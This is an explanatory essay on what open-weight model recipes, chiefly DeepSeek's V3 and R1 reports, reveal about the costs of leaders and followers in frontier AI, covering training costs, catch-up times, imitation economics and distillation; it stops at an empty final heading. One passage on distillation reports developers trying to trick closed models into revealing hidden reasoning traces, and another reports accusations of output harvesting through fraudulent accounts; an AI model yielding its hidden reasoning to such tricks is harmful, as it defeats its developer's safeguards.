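# What the recipes of fast-following open models reveal about building frontier AI

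## What is an open recipe, and what do outsiders infer from it?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. Many developers of such models also publish a technical report describing the architecture, data, training stages, computing power ("compute"), and sometimes the cost. This account is the model's *open recipe*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed and disclose little about how they train them, so investors, researchers and governments use open recipes to estimate what the closed laboratories had to discover and how much they had to spend.

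Most open recipes, though, describe how to reach a level that another laboratory reached first. The laboratory that first shows a capability is the *leader* on it, and one that reproduces it later is a *follower*. A laboratory can lead on one capability and follow on another. OpenAI led on "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, when it announced o1 in September 2024. Google, a closed laboratory, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, both followed within months. Open models tend to be the followers. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks AI progress, and its running page *Open-weight models* puts the best open models four months behind the closed frontier on average since January 2026, and six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

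DeepSeek made open recipes famous. In late December 2024 it released V3, a general-purpose model, with a report that put the cost of training at $5.576 million. In January 2025 it added R1, a reasoning model trained from V3 that came close to o1. To outsiders, it seemed that if a small company could do this for under $6 million, the closed laboratories had wasted billions. On Monday 27 January the shares of Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, fell by almost 17 percent, a loss of nearly $600 billion in market value. Kahn (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* that investors were questioning their assumptions about the whole business, and critics of US export controls on advanced chips pointed to DeepSeek as evidence that the controls were not working. The companies that buy the chips soon came under scrutiny too, and CNBC's *After DeepSeek, Nvidia and the AI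 boom hyper scalers* (2025) named Microsoft's AI spending plans in particular.

### How developers build a current model

Training begins with *pre-training*. Developers split a large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model predict each next token. After each batch, the training software adjusts the model's weights, also called parameters, to improve its predictions. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token, a design called a mixture of experts. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. This stage took about 96 percent of the GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip) that DeepSeek reported. It produces a base model, which has learned a great deal from the text but only continues whatever text it receives.

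The later stages are called *post-training*. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), developers collect examples of good answers and train the model to reproduce them. People or another model can write these examples. DeepSeek, for instance, used its own R1 series to teach V3 to reason.

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model attempts a task repeatedly, a reward scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Mathematics suits this method because a program can check the answers, so developers can train on millions of problems without human graders, as Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* explains. Before a full-size run, developers try variations on small models and keep what works.

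RL on written-out reasoning was still new when R1 appeared. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay published in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that laboratories had mainly scaled up pre-training from 2020 to 2023 and had turned to this kind of RL in 2024. He wrote that everyone was still spending so little on it that going from $0.1 million to $1 million could bring huge gains. Any company with a strong pre-trained model could therefore afford to build a reasoning model for the moment, but he expected this to change quickly as spending on RL rose toward hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

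### What DeepSeek published and what it left out

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is very specific about architecture and settings. The network has 61 layers, and in most of them eight of 256 specialised sub-networks process each token, along with one that processes every token. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, rose to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 steps, stayed there until the model had seen 10 trillion tokens, and then fell tenfold over the next 4.3 trillion. A competent team that had the data could use numbers like these to configure much the same run.

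DeepSeek is far vaguer about its data. It raised the share of mathematics and code relative to its previous model, added languages beyond English and Chinese, and cut redundant text. But its section on data construction names no sources, which is a serious gap. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, called data quality the number one determinant of model quality. He also said that replicating V3 without the data would cost far more than an estimate based on GPU hours.

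Open recipes also usually omit failed experiments. DeepSeek notes in a single sentence that its cost figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, the trial runs in which developers change one component to see what it contributes. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Lambert writes that his team settled on the post-training recipe for Tülu 3, an open model, after fine-tuning about 1,000 models, only one of which would count toward a cost figure like DeepSeek's.

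An open recipe also doesn't normally give the developer's total spending. Sam Winter-Levy, in a discussion at the Carnegie Endowment (2025), said that DeepSeek's cost figure almost certainly covered only the marginal cost and left out the data centres, chip purchases and technical team. He still thought DeepSeek had clearly trained its model more efficiently than its US competitors.

### From a recipe to a verdict on the leaders

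Readers drew conclusions of very different strength from the same report. The programmer Simon Willison noted that V3 scored comparably to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and concluded that a frontier-class model, "at least for the 2024 version of the frontier", now cost less than $6 million to train. *DeepSeek’s Disruption*, from the British defence institute RUSI, went beyond this claim about the cost of repeating a result and argued that cutting-edge AI no longer depended exclusively on massive computing resources. *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, was more cautious. It said R1 called into question the belief that large compute budgets gave US firms a decisive advantage, but fell short of a true Sputnik moment.

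The best-documented comparison in this debate is between the open recipes of two open-weight models, with no closed laboratory involved. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.788 million GPU hours with the 30.84 million used for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, about eleven times as many, and rates Llama's performance as comparable or worse. It infers that better algorithms could keep raising capabilities even if growth in compute stopped.

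Comparable figures for the closed laboratories are mostly missing. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* points out that US companies had never disclosed their actual training costs, and that the hundreds of millions their executives mention probably include hardware, staff and research. Epoch AI's later *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that o1 took ten times as much training compute as R1. Epoch calls the o1 figure a speculative "guesstimate" because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training.

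The verdict that the leaders overspent needs more premises than people usually write down:

1. The follower's model matches the leader's.
2. The follower spent X to build it.
3. A capability takes about the same resources whoever builds it, and whenever they do.
4. So the leader needed about X, and spent the rest needlessly.

The first premise was only roughly true in January 2025. Amodei, whose company sells a rival product, described V3 as close to US models seven to ten months older and said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained much better at real-world coding. The second premise mistakenly applied V3's widely quoted price to R1, the model that set off the panic. Second Thoughts cites an outside estimate that R1 cost a few million dollars more, possibly as much as $10 million.

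Even if the match were perfect and X were accurate, the conclusion would still depend on the third premise. That premise is doubtful, because costs change with time and with what the builder already knows.

### Three costs that the inference runs together

The cost figure in an open recipe is mainly evidence of what it costs to reproduce a capability now, using everything that has become public since the leader got there. By Just Security's rule, algorithmic advances alone halve training costs every eight months. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 22 months before the DeepSeek panic of January 2025, and 2^(22/8) is about 6.7. Repeating GPT-4 by then should have taken less than a sixth of the original compute bill, even if the original run wasted nothing and chips had not improved. Amodei guesses that costs fall by a factor of four a year, which gives a factor of nearly 13 over the same period.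 Just Security concludes that a final training run for a GPT-4-level model should have cost about $3 million by then, so DeepSeek's figure looks ordinary.

The cost of *discovering* the capability is a separate figure, which includes the approaches that failed and the years in which nobody knew whether the thing would work. OpenAI spent years on the research behind o1, and Second Thoughts guesses that the full cost would be hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese practitioners drew the same distinction at a closed-door session on 26 January 2025, which Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe as a gathering of dozens of AI researchers, investors and industry insiders. According to the notes in Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek*, one view was that followers need a tenth of the resources explorers do, because explorers have to train many models. Nobody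 there seems to have shown a calculation, so the factor of ten is best read as an informed impression.

The third quantity is the closed laboratory's *total* spending, which covers salaries, data centres, serving customers, products unrelated to the capability in question, and research toward future models. Amodei writes that both DeepSeek and the US companies own many more chips than their headline models used, and that they use the rest for research and for larger models that are not ready for release.

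"Six million against billions" compares part of the first quantity with the third. Amodei objected to this comparison and offered a closer one, saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If "a few" means two to five, that is between four and nine times the figure for V3. No outsider can check his figure, and he had an interest in making the gap look small. Still, the ratio would have to be too low by a factor of a hundred for the popular comparison to be right.

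### What a follower's recipe proves all the same

Followers have three advantages that could make these quantities differ. The first two can lower a follower's costs. It knows before it starts that the capability is within reach, which Epoch AI likens to the "four minute mile", where one laboratory's breakthrough persuades the others to put effort into copying it. It can also train on the outputs of the leader's finished model, which the leader could not do. The third advantage can make the follower's model look closer to the leader's than it is, because the follower can choose its data and tasks with an eye to the benchmarks on which everyone will compare the two models. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) describes public benchmarks as "a bit easier to overfit to", which adds to the temptation.

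A good reply to all of this is that if a team uses a certain procedure and amount of compute to build a model with the capability, then those are sufficient, no matter who thought of the procedure or how many hints they had. One V3-class model trained on a cluster of 2,048 chips is enough to refute the claim that such a model requires a cluster of 100,000. On this view, the follower's advantages explain how DeepSeek found the steps so fast, but not why the steps cost so little. A leader who had stumbled on the same steps earlier would have spent a similar amount. Money went into dead ends because the leaders didn't yet know which steps would work, not because the capability required it. Sufficiency is also what matters for estimating how many other companies or countries could now build such a model.

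Outsiders can also test part of a recipe. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, which for V3 gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses its own scaling formulas to get 2.9 × 10²⁴, which it converts into about 2.5 million GPU hours. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million, which is consistent with the published model. But the check relies on DeepSeek's token count, and Amodei mentions in a footnote that outsiders can verify the size of a downloadable model but not the number of tokens used to train it. Second Thoughts adds that write-ups as detailed as DeepSeek's would be hard to fake, so the company cannot simply have copied OpenAI. Despite his doubts about the $5.5 million figure, Lambert took V3 as evidence that much of modern AI development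 is "not magic" but careful engineering that adds up.

This argument is sound, but it shows only that the *whole* list of ingredients is sufficient. V3's list includes a corpus that DeepSeek has not described and examples from another DeepSeek model, whose development the $5.576 million does not cover. If an ingredient came from a leader's model, the recipe is sufficient only once that leader has built its model.

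Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from its Claude models for training. Anthropic argued that outsiders who didn't know about such campaigns had "incorrectly taken" the laboratories' rapid progress as evidence that innovation could get around export controls. It said this progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models.

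Anthropic has a stake in both halves of this claim. It competes with the laboratories it accuses, and it has long lobbied for export controls, which it defends in the same announcement on the ground that extraction at scale requires advanced chips. Thirteen months earlier, Amodei had instead attributed DeepSeek's results to talented engineers and the ordinary fall in costs, and had expressly taken no position on reports of distillation. He also concluded then that the controls mattered more than ever. Anthropic may still be right, and it had access to account records that nobody outside could see. But the evidence in its announcement is limited to counts of exchanges and descriptions of the requests in the prompts, with no measurement of how much any of the three companies' models improved as a result.

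## How much does it help to know that a capability is achievable?

A follower learns from a leader's release even if it never prompts the new model. The release shows that the capability is achievable, and it usually also reveals something about the method, because the announcement names a technique or researchers give talks about it. Knowing that the capability is achievable affects whether a laboratory funds the search for a method and how long it keeps funding it while experiments fail, whereas knowing something about the method shortens the search. This difference matters when estimating a leader's spending from a follower's, as an example with invented numbers shows.

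### A search among ten methods

Suppose a laboratory wants a new capability and has ten candidate methods. Testing a method takes 1 unit of effort, and the result is always accurate. There is a 30 percent chance that exactly one method works, with each equally likely to be the one, and a 70 percent chance that none does.

The leader tests the methods one at a time until one works or it has tried them all. If one works, it is equally likely to come up first, second or tenth, so the leader runs (1 + 2 + … + 10) / 10 = 5.5 tests on average. If none works, it runs all 10. Its average spending is therefore

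0.3 × 5.5 + 0.7 × 10 = 1.65 + 7 = 8.65.

Only three searches in ten succeed, so the leader spends 8.65 / 0.3 = 28.8 per success.

A follower who knows that one of ten approaches works, but not which one, needs 5.5 attempts on average to find it. If hints also narrow the options to three, the average falls to (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2.

The leader's 28.8 per success includes the cost of failed searches on other questions. For every success, the leader makes 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33 searches that find nothing, at 10 each, which accounts for 23.3 of the total. The successful search costs the remaining 5.5, the same as it costs the follower who knew only that an answer existed. Knowing only that an answer exists therefore saves the money that would have gone into searches with nothing to find, but it doesn't reduce the cost of a successful search, whereas hints do both.

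Knowing only that a capability is achievable has a bigger effect on the decision to start. The leader breaks even only if a success is worth at least 28.8, while the follower needs just 5.5. If the capability is worth 15 to each of them, only the follower should look for it. Failures should also discourage the leader more than the follower. After nine failures, the leader should think there is only about a 4 percent chance that the tenth method works (0.03 / 0.73), while the follower knows that it must work.

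Real tests are less reliable than those in the example. A good method can fail because of a bug or because the trial run was too small, and a leader may then dismiss it for years. A follower who knows that something in the area works has a reason to go back and check, so this knowledge helps more when tests are unreliable.

### RoseTTAFold: following with a few hints

One of the cleanest cases comes from biology. AlphaFold 2, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, and it stood out at the CASP14 competition in 2020. Academics then built a rival, RoseTTAFold, that came fairly close to it within seven months, by Epoch AI's count. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) described RoseTTAFold on 15 July 2021. DeepMind published the full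 AlphaFold 2 method the same day, too late to help the academics.

They did have hints about how AlphaFold 2 worked. According to Epoch AI, they knew it was a single trained system that turned aligned sequences of related proteins into a finished structure. They knew it used attention, which lets a network weigh how parts of its input bear on one another, and had a component designed to handle rotations in space consistently. They did not know the specific architecture, the formulas DeepMind used to score errors during training, or its training innovations.

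Their own design was different. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, a 2026 review, describes a network that processes the sequence, the distances between amino acids and the spatial coordinates together, passing information among all three. The team trained it on experimentally determined structures, so training on AlphaFold 2's predictions does not explain the result. This makes the case much easier to interpret than most cases involving language models.

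RoseTTAFold did not fully match AlphaFold 2, however. On TM-score, which measures how closely a predicted structure resembles the real one, RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3 percent and AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2 percent, according to Epoch AI's reading of a published chart. Epoch AI also estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ operations to train and AlphaFold 2 took 3 × 10²¹, which would mean that RoseTTAFold needed about half the compute.

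That comparison is fragile because it depends on the chips' assumed peak speed. Epoch AI based its estimate on the team's report of using 64 Nvidia V100 chips for four weeks, and assumed 16-bit arithmetic at 30 percent of peak speed. Its result implies a peak of about 30 trillion operations per second per chip. Nvidia rates the V100's specialised matrix units at about 125 trillion, which would raise the estimate to nearly 6 × 10²¹ operations, twice AlphaFold 2's total. Epoch AI guesses that AlphaFold 2 was the more compute-efficient system overall.

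RoseTTAFold is decent evidence about how much time a follower needs, but poor evidence about how much compute. Knowing that the problem was solvable, and roughly how, was enough for an expert team to get most of the way to a solution in about half a year. The team's existing expertise also helped, since it included members of the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design.

### What o1 gave away, and how quickly others followed

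OpenAI did not publish the details of o1, but its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024), attributed the model's abilities to large-scale RL on its written-out reasoning. It called the training process "highly data-efficient" and reported results, such as a score that would place o1 among the top 500 students in the United States in a qualifier for the national Mathematical Olympiad.

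In the example, the results proved that one of the methods worked, and the mention of RL showed everyone which group of methods to try first. The remark about data also helped, because it suggested that a lab without a very large stock of worked solutions could still try.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that month that OpenAI had published little explicit information about how the training worked. Observers thought the training had used human-produced examples of step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI soon gave more hints in a talk posted on 4 October, also called *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), in which three of its researchers discussed how o1 used RL to learn to break problems into smaller steps and correct its own errors.

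DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model online in November 2024 and released R1 in January 2025, four months after o1's announcement. Moonshot released its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 the same month. Epoch AI says several laboratories followed o1 within months, sometimes with several times less training compute.

Epoch AI's author has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reimplemented the idea about two weeks after the announcement, and finds the claim plausible. If this hearsay is true, the speed probably reflects Anthropic's starting point more than OpenAI's hints, because two weeks is enough time to carry out a plan but not to search for one.

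The announcement alone can't explain why this capability was copied in four months. R1's developers could add RL to V3, a base model they already had. A follower that needs a new pre-training run must wait for it to finish, and Epoch AI puts that wait at perhaps three months, even for a laboratory that understood the leader's method on the day of release. RL was also still cheap, as Amodei pointed out. And DeepSeek may have trained on OpenAI's outputs, though OpenAI declined to give Fortune (2025) details of its evidence.

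### Catch-up times in three eras

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues give a longer series of catch-up times in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis in August 2026. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and "agentic" work, in which models carry out long tasks with software tools. For each era, they combine scores on benchmarks suited to its models and measure how long open models took to match leading closed ones.

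| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

The 17 months follows from their main claim that open models take half as long in each new era to catch the closed model that began it. The version of R1 that alarmed investors in January 2025 is not in the table because it was still 12.1 points behind o1 on their composite score. DeepSeek closed that gap with an updated version in May. It took DeepSeek four months to come close to o1 and about twice as long to match it.

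Cloutier and colleagues call the halving "remarkably consistent", which overstates the evidence from three eras. Half of 8.5 months is 4.25, but catching up in the agentic era took 4.8 or 6 months, depending on the pair of models. The early scaling era was not uniformly slow either. By their own scores, DeepSeek's V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024 (94.1 against 95.5), only seven months after GPT-4o came out.

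The trend also looks different if we measure the lag in the leaders' releases instead of months. They report that the leading laboratories released a model every 120 days on average in the reasoning era, and every 51 days in the agentic era. So the 8.5-month lag in the reasoning era was a little over two releases, and the 4.8-month lag in the agentic era was almost three. By this count the followers aren't catching up, although each release may now be a smaller step.

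Even a perfect measure of these lags would not isolate the value of knowing that something works, because the lags also reflect hints, training on closed models' outputs and the choice of benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues admit that they still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for daily work, even though Moonshot's Kimi K3 may score higher on their composite. The lags can still give an upper limit on how long the remaining search took. If the follower really has matched the leader, any searching it still had to do after the release fitted into the lag, along with the training.

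### What imitation costs in other industries

In 1981, the economists Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first empirical study of the cost of imitating new products. Mansfield later summarised it in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. The study covered 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. Competitors had already imitated 34 of them, and the innovating firms supplied estimates for the other 14.

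On average, imitators spent about 65 percent as much as innovators and took about 70 percent as long, but the costs varied widely. For about half of the products, imitators spent either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent as much as innovators. For about one product in seven, they spent at least as much. Mansfield attributes many of these cases to the innovator's know-how, the specialised experience that patents don't disclose and rivals can't easily get.

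A ratio of 65 percent seems hard to reconcile with the view from the January 2025 closed-door session that followers need a tenth of what explorers do. Much of the difference may come from what each figure counts. Mansfield's costs include building plants and starting up manufacturing and marketing, which an imitator also has to pay for. They are also the costs of particular products, so they apparently leave out the innovator's failures on other projects.

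In the search example, the follower's relative cost depends heavily on whether the leader's failures on other questions are counted. Suppose each party also spends 4.5 units on building once it has found the right method (a figure chosen to reproduce Mansfield's average). The follower with hints then spends 2 + 4.5 = 6.5 units, which is 65 percent of the 5.5 + 4.5 = 10 units the leader spends on the successful project. If the leader's total also includes its failures on other questions, it rises to 28.8 + 4.5 = 33.3 units, and the follower has spent only about 20 percent as much. An outsider estimating the leader's spending from the follower's therefore needs a much smaller correction for one successful project than for the cost of running a laboratory that makes discoveries.

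Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked research managers what it typically costs to duplicate a competitor's innovation, as a percentage of the innovator's research and development (R&D) cost. For a major unpatented product, the median answer was between 51 and 75 percent in 58 of 127 industries, and between 76 and 100 percent in another 40. It was 50 percent or less in only 18. Duplication took one to three years in 89 of 129 industries, and less than a year in 25. These are managers' opinions in broad ranges, but they agree quite well with Mansfield's product data.

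The managers also rated ways of learning about a rival's technology on a scale from 1 to 7. Taking the product apart scored 4.83 for new products but 4.07 for new manufacturing processes. A training recipe is more like a process, because someone who has the finished model can study what it does but can't easily work out the data and experiments that produced it. The managers rated independent research highest for both products and processes.

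A firm that copies others to avoid paying for research may still need to do some of its own. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that firms do research partly to learn from competitors and from outside sources such as universities. In the model in Cohen and Levinthal (1990), *Absorptive Capacity*, a firm's knowledge comes from its own research plus whatever part of outside knowledge it can absorb, and that part depends on how much research it does. To use a rival's findings, a firm needs people who can recognise which ones are useful and make them work. It needs more of these people if the knowledge is poorly written down or the field is moving fast.

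In this model, leaks can encourage research, because a firm that does more research gets more out of everyone else's leaks. Economists had usually assumed that leaks discourage research, because competitors share the benefit.

Cohen and Levinthal tested the model on 1,719 business units of 318 American firms, using research spending from 1975 to 1977. They had no direct measure of how hard it was to learn in each industry, so they assumed that firms find it harder to use findings from basic science than findings from applied fields, which are closer to their needs. If so, relevant basic science should raise a firm's own research spending more than relevant applied science does. It did, except that computer science, an applied field, had an effect similar to that of some basic sciences. They suggested that the field's rapid pace might be the reason.

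This evidence is indirect and decades old, but AI has the features that make learning difficult in the model. The field moves fast, and much of the know-how never appears in papers. Consistent with this, Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer of open models, still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. They would have little reason to do so if they could already learn what they needed from the leaders' releases. Epoch AI doubts that copying innovations could make up for having a tenth of a leader's compute.

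### Were the followers already on their way?

A short lag might have little to do with the leader's release. Several laboratories read the same papers and buy the same chips, so they may reach the same idea at about the same time, and the first to publish gets called the leader. Evidence suggests this happened with reasoning models. Cloutier and colleagues write that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on test-time compute, the computation a model does before it answers. They add that OpenAI's earlier research and hiring had pointed toward reasoning. The rumour about Anthropic, if accurate, fits this account.

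The objection is probably partly right, but many laboratories publish on an idea without investing heavily in it, and o1 gave them a reason to invest. To separate the two effects, we would need dated internal plans from before and after 12 September 2024, which no follower has published.

Parallel discovery would help outsiders who use open recipes to judge the leaders. A laboratory that would have found a method without a leader's example does the same kind of work as the leader, so its spending is a better guide to what the leader had to spend. Outsiders would still need to know about the laboratory's failed experiments, which open recipes usually omit.

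Release dates cause a different problem, because a leader may finish a model long before anyone else hears of it. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. They estimate a delay of 114 days for Anthropic's more recent Mythos and Fable models, assuming Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026.

The leader's release date is the right starting point for measuring how fast a follower can react to the news, since that is when the news arrives. Measuring how far ahead the leader was also requires adding the time the leader held its finished model before release and subtracting the time the follower held its own. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long it held o1, though Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI had probably finished the model some time before announcing it. If OpenAI held o1 as long as it held GPT-4, its lead over the May 2025 update of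 R1 was nearly 16 months, less whatever time DeepSeek held that update before release.

Followers can also learn that a capability is achievable before the model that has it is released. Lambert writes that people in Silicon Valley accept that staff chat with friends about their models' latest technical secrets. A follower with such friends may start work before the release, in which case the time between the two releases understates how long the follower took.

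Leaders also learn from followers. DeepSeek published its methods for saving memory and for running RL, and Epoch AI points out that the laboratories with the most compute can copy such work as easily as anyone, especially when the models are open. Researchers also move between leaders and followers in both directions. A survey-based study of US manufacturers by Arora, Cohen and a co-author suggests that the strongest firms mostly bring their own inventions to market and use outside knowledge to improve them, while less capable firms are more likely to release imitations. If AI laboratories behave in the same way, a leader's next model will also draw on work that the leader didn't pay for, and the leader's spending will understate the cost of discovering everything in the model.

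## What does training on a stronger model's outputs transfer?

A follower can also train its model on answers collected from the leader's model. Most people now call this distillation, with the leader's model as the *teacher* and the follower's as the *student*. Experiments suggest that a student quickly picks up the teacher's way of working through problems but learns few new facts, and that it still needs RL of its own.

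### From prompts to a trained student

A developer who wants to distil a reasoning model usually goes through these steps:

1. Collect prompts, such as competition problems or questions from online forums.
2. Have the teacher answer them, if possible with its reasoning traces, the text it writes before each answer.
3. Remove answers that are wrong or badly written.
4. Train the student to reproduce the rest, which is ordinary SFT.
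5. Continue with RL on the student's own attempts.

Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that good prompts are now often the hardest thing to get, and that a typical SFT set has around a million of them. He adds that answers without reasoning traces would be very hard to train on. Closed laboratories now usually hide these traces. In *Lecture 7* of his online course on post-training, Lambert says that developers responded by trying harder to trick closed models into revealing them and by turning to open models, whose traces anyone can read.

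Once a good teacher model exists, generating examples from it takes little compute. To create the data for R1, DeepSeek had an intermediate version of the model answer each reasoning prompt several times and kept only correct answers, which gave it about 600,000 examples. It added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other general tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that describes the model, reports 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all. Creating them took 5,000 GPU hours, compared with 142,000 for training R1 and R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason through RL alone.

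### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

"Distillation" originally meant something narrower, which Lambert traces to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and software then picks one. In *strict distillation*, the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which in this case is

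L(strict) = − Σⱼ Σₖ qⱼ(k) log pⱼ(k)

where qⱼ(k) is the teacher's probability for token k at position j, given the prompt and everything before that position, and pⱼ(k) is the student's. The sums cover every position in the text and every token in the vocabulary.

When developers have only the teacher's text, they use just the token uⱼ that the teacher actually wrote at each position:

L(text) = − Σⱼ log pⱼ(uⱼ)

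Suppose the teacher's probabilities for the next word are 0.6 for "therefore", 0.3 for "so" and 0.1 for "but", while the student's are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The strict loss is 0.6 × 1.61 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 0.69 = 1.40. The text loss is 1.61 if the teacher wrote "therefore", 1.20 if it wrote "so" and 0.69 if it wrote "but". The teacher writes them 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time, so the text loss also averages 1.40. Training on text therefore pushes the student toward the same target, but each example shows only one draw from the teacher's probabilities, so the student needs more examples.

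A closed model normally allows only the second method. Developers use the model through an API, an interface for other programs, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that these APIs don't expose the information strict distillation needs. Even if they did, Lambert notes, matching probabilities token by token requires both models to split text into tokens the same way, which models from different companies rarely do.

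### What R1's examples did for other models

DeepSeek used its 800,000 examples to train six smaller students, built on open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. It also trained its own V3 base model on them as a step toward the final R1, so V3 is in effect a seventh student. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the version published in *Nature*, gives scores for that step and for the intermediate model that wrote the reasoning examples.

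| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
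| DeepSeek V3 base, 671 billion | 78.1 | 95.4 | 71.2 | 64.6 |
| *Intermediate R1 (the teacher)* | 74.0 | 95.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| *Final R1* | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

AIME is a math competition for strong American school students, and its 2024 edition has 30 problems. MATH-500 also consists of competition math problems. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions at PhD level, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

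The smallest student kept 86 percent of R1's score on MATH-500, but only 26 percent on LiveCodeBench. It scored 33.8 on GPQA, not far above the 25 that guessing would give. The student beat the best closed models on some tests, which DeepSeek thought remarkable for such a small model. It beat GPT-4o by 28.9 to 9.3 on AIME and had a higher rating on the competitive programming site Codeforces, 954 against 759, but it lost by 33.8 to 49.9 on GPQA and by 16.9 to 32.9 on LiveCodeBench. The mathematics scores make the two smallest students look a little better than they otherwise would, because DeepSeek built them on versions of Qwen that already specialised in mathematics.

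The Qwen students almost certainly learned from R1's text, not from its full probabilities, as Epoch AI states in a note. *DeepSeek-R1* describes ordinary SFT on the 800,000 examples and never mentions giving the students probabilities, and Qwen and Llama split text into tokens differently from DeepSeek's models. Learning from text makes the experiment more relevant to followers, because a closed model's customers can get its text but not its probabilities. However, the students had R1-quality traces, which customers can't easily get from a closed model.

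### Distillation against RL on the same base

DeepSeek also tested whether a 32-billion-parameter model could do as well without a teacher. It trained the Qwen2.5-32B base model with RL on mathematics, code and science for more than 10,000 steps. If each step used 512 attempts, as in R1-Zero's training, the model made over 5 million attempts.

| Qwen2.5-32B trained by | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
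|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1's examples alone | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Distillation scored higher on every test, by 2.7 to 25.6 points. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) made a similar comparison on the same base model with far less data. It fine-tuned the model on R1's answers to the 920 AIME problems set between 1983 and 2023, and found that this could beat RL without a teacher.

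These are fair comparisons of what a developer should do once R1 exists, but they don't show that distillation is a cheaper way to create the ability to reason, because somebody first had to train R1. RL alone may also look worse on a small student than it would on a leader's model. In DeepSeek's early trials, RL gave no meaningful gains on AIME with a 7-billion-parameter model or a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, but it worked with models of 32 billion parameters and more. DeepSeek concluded that going "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still take stronger base models and "larger-scale reinforcement learning".

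### How many examples does a student need?

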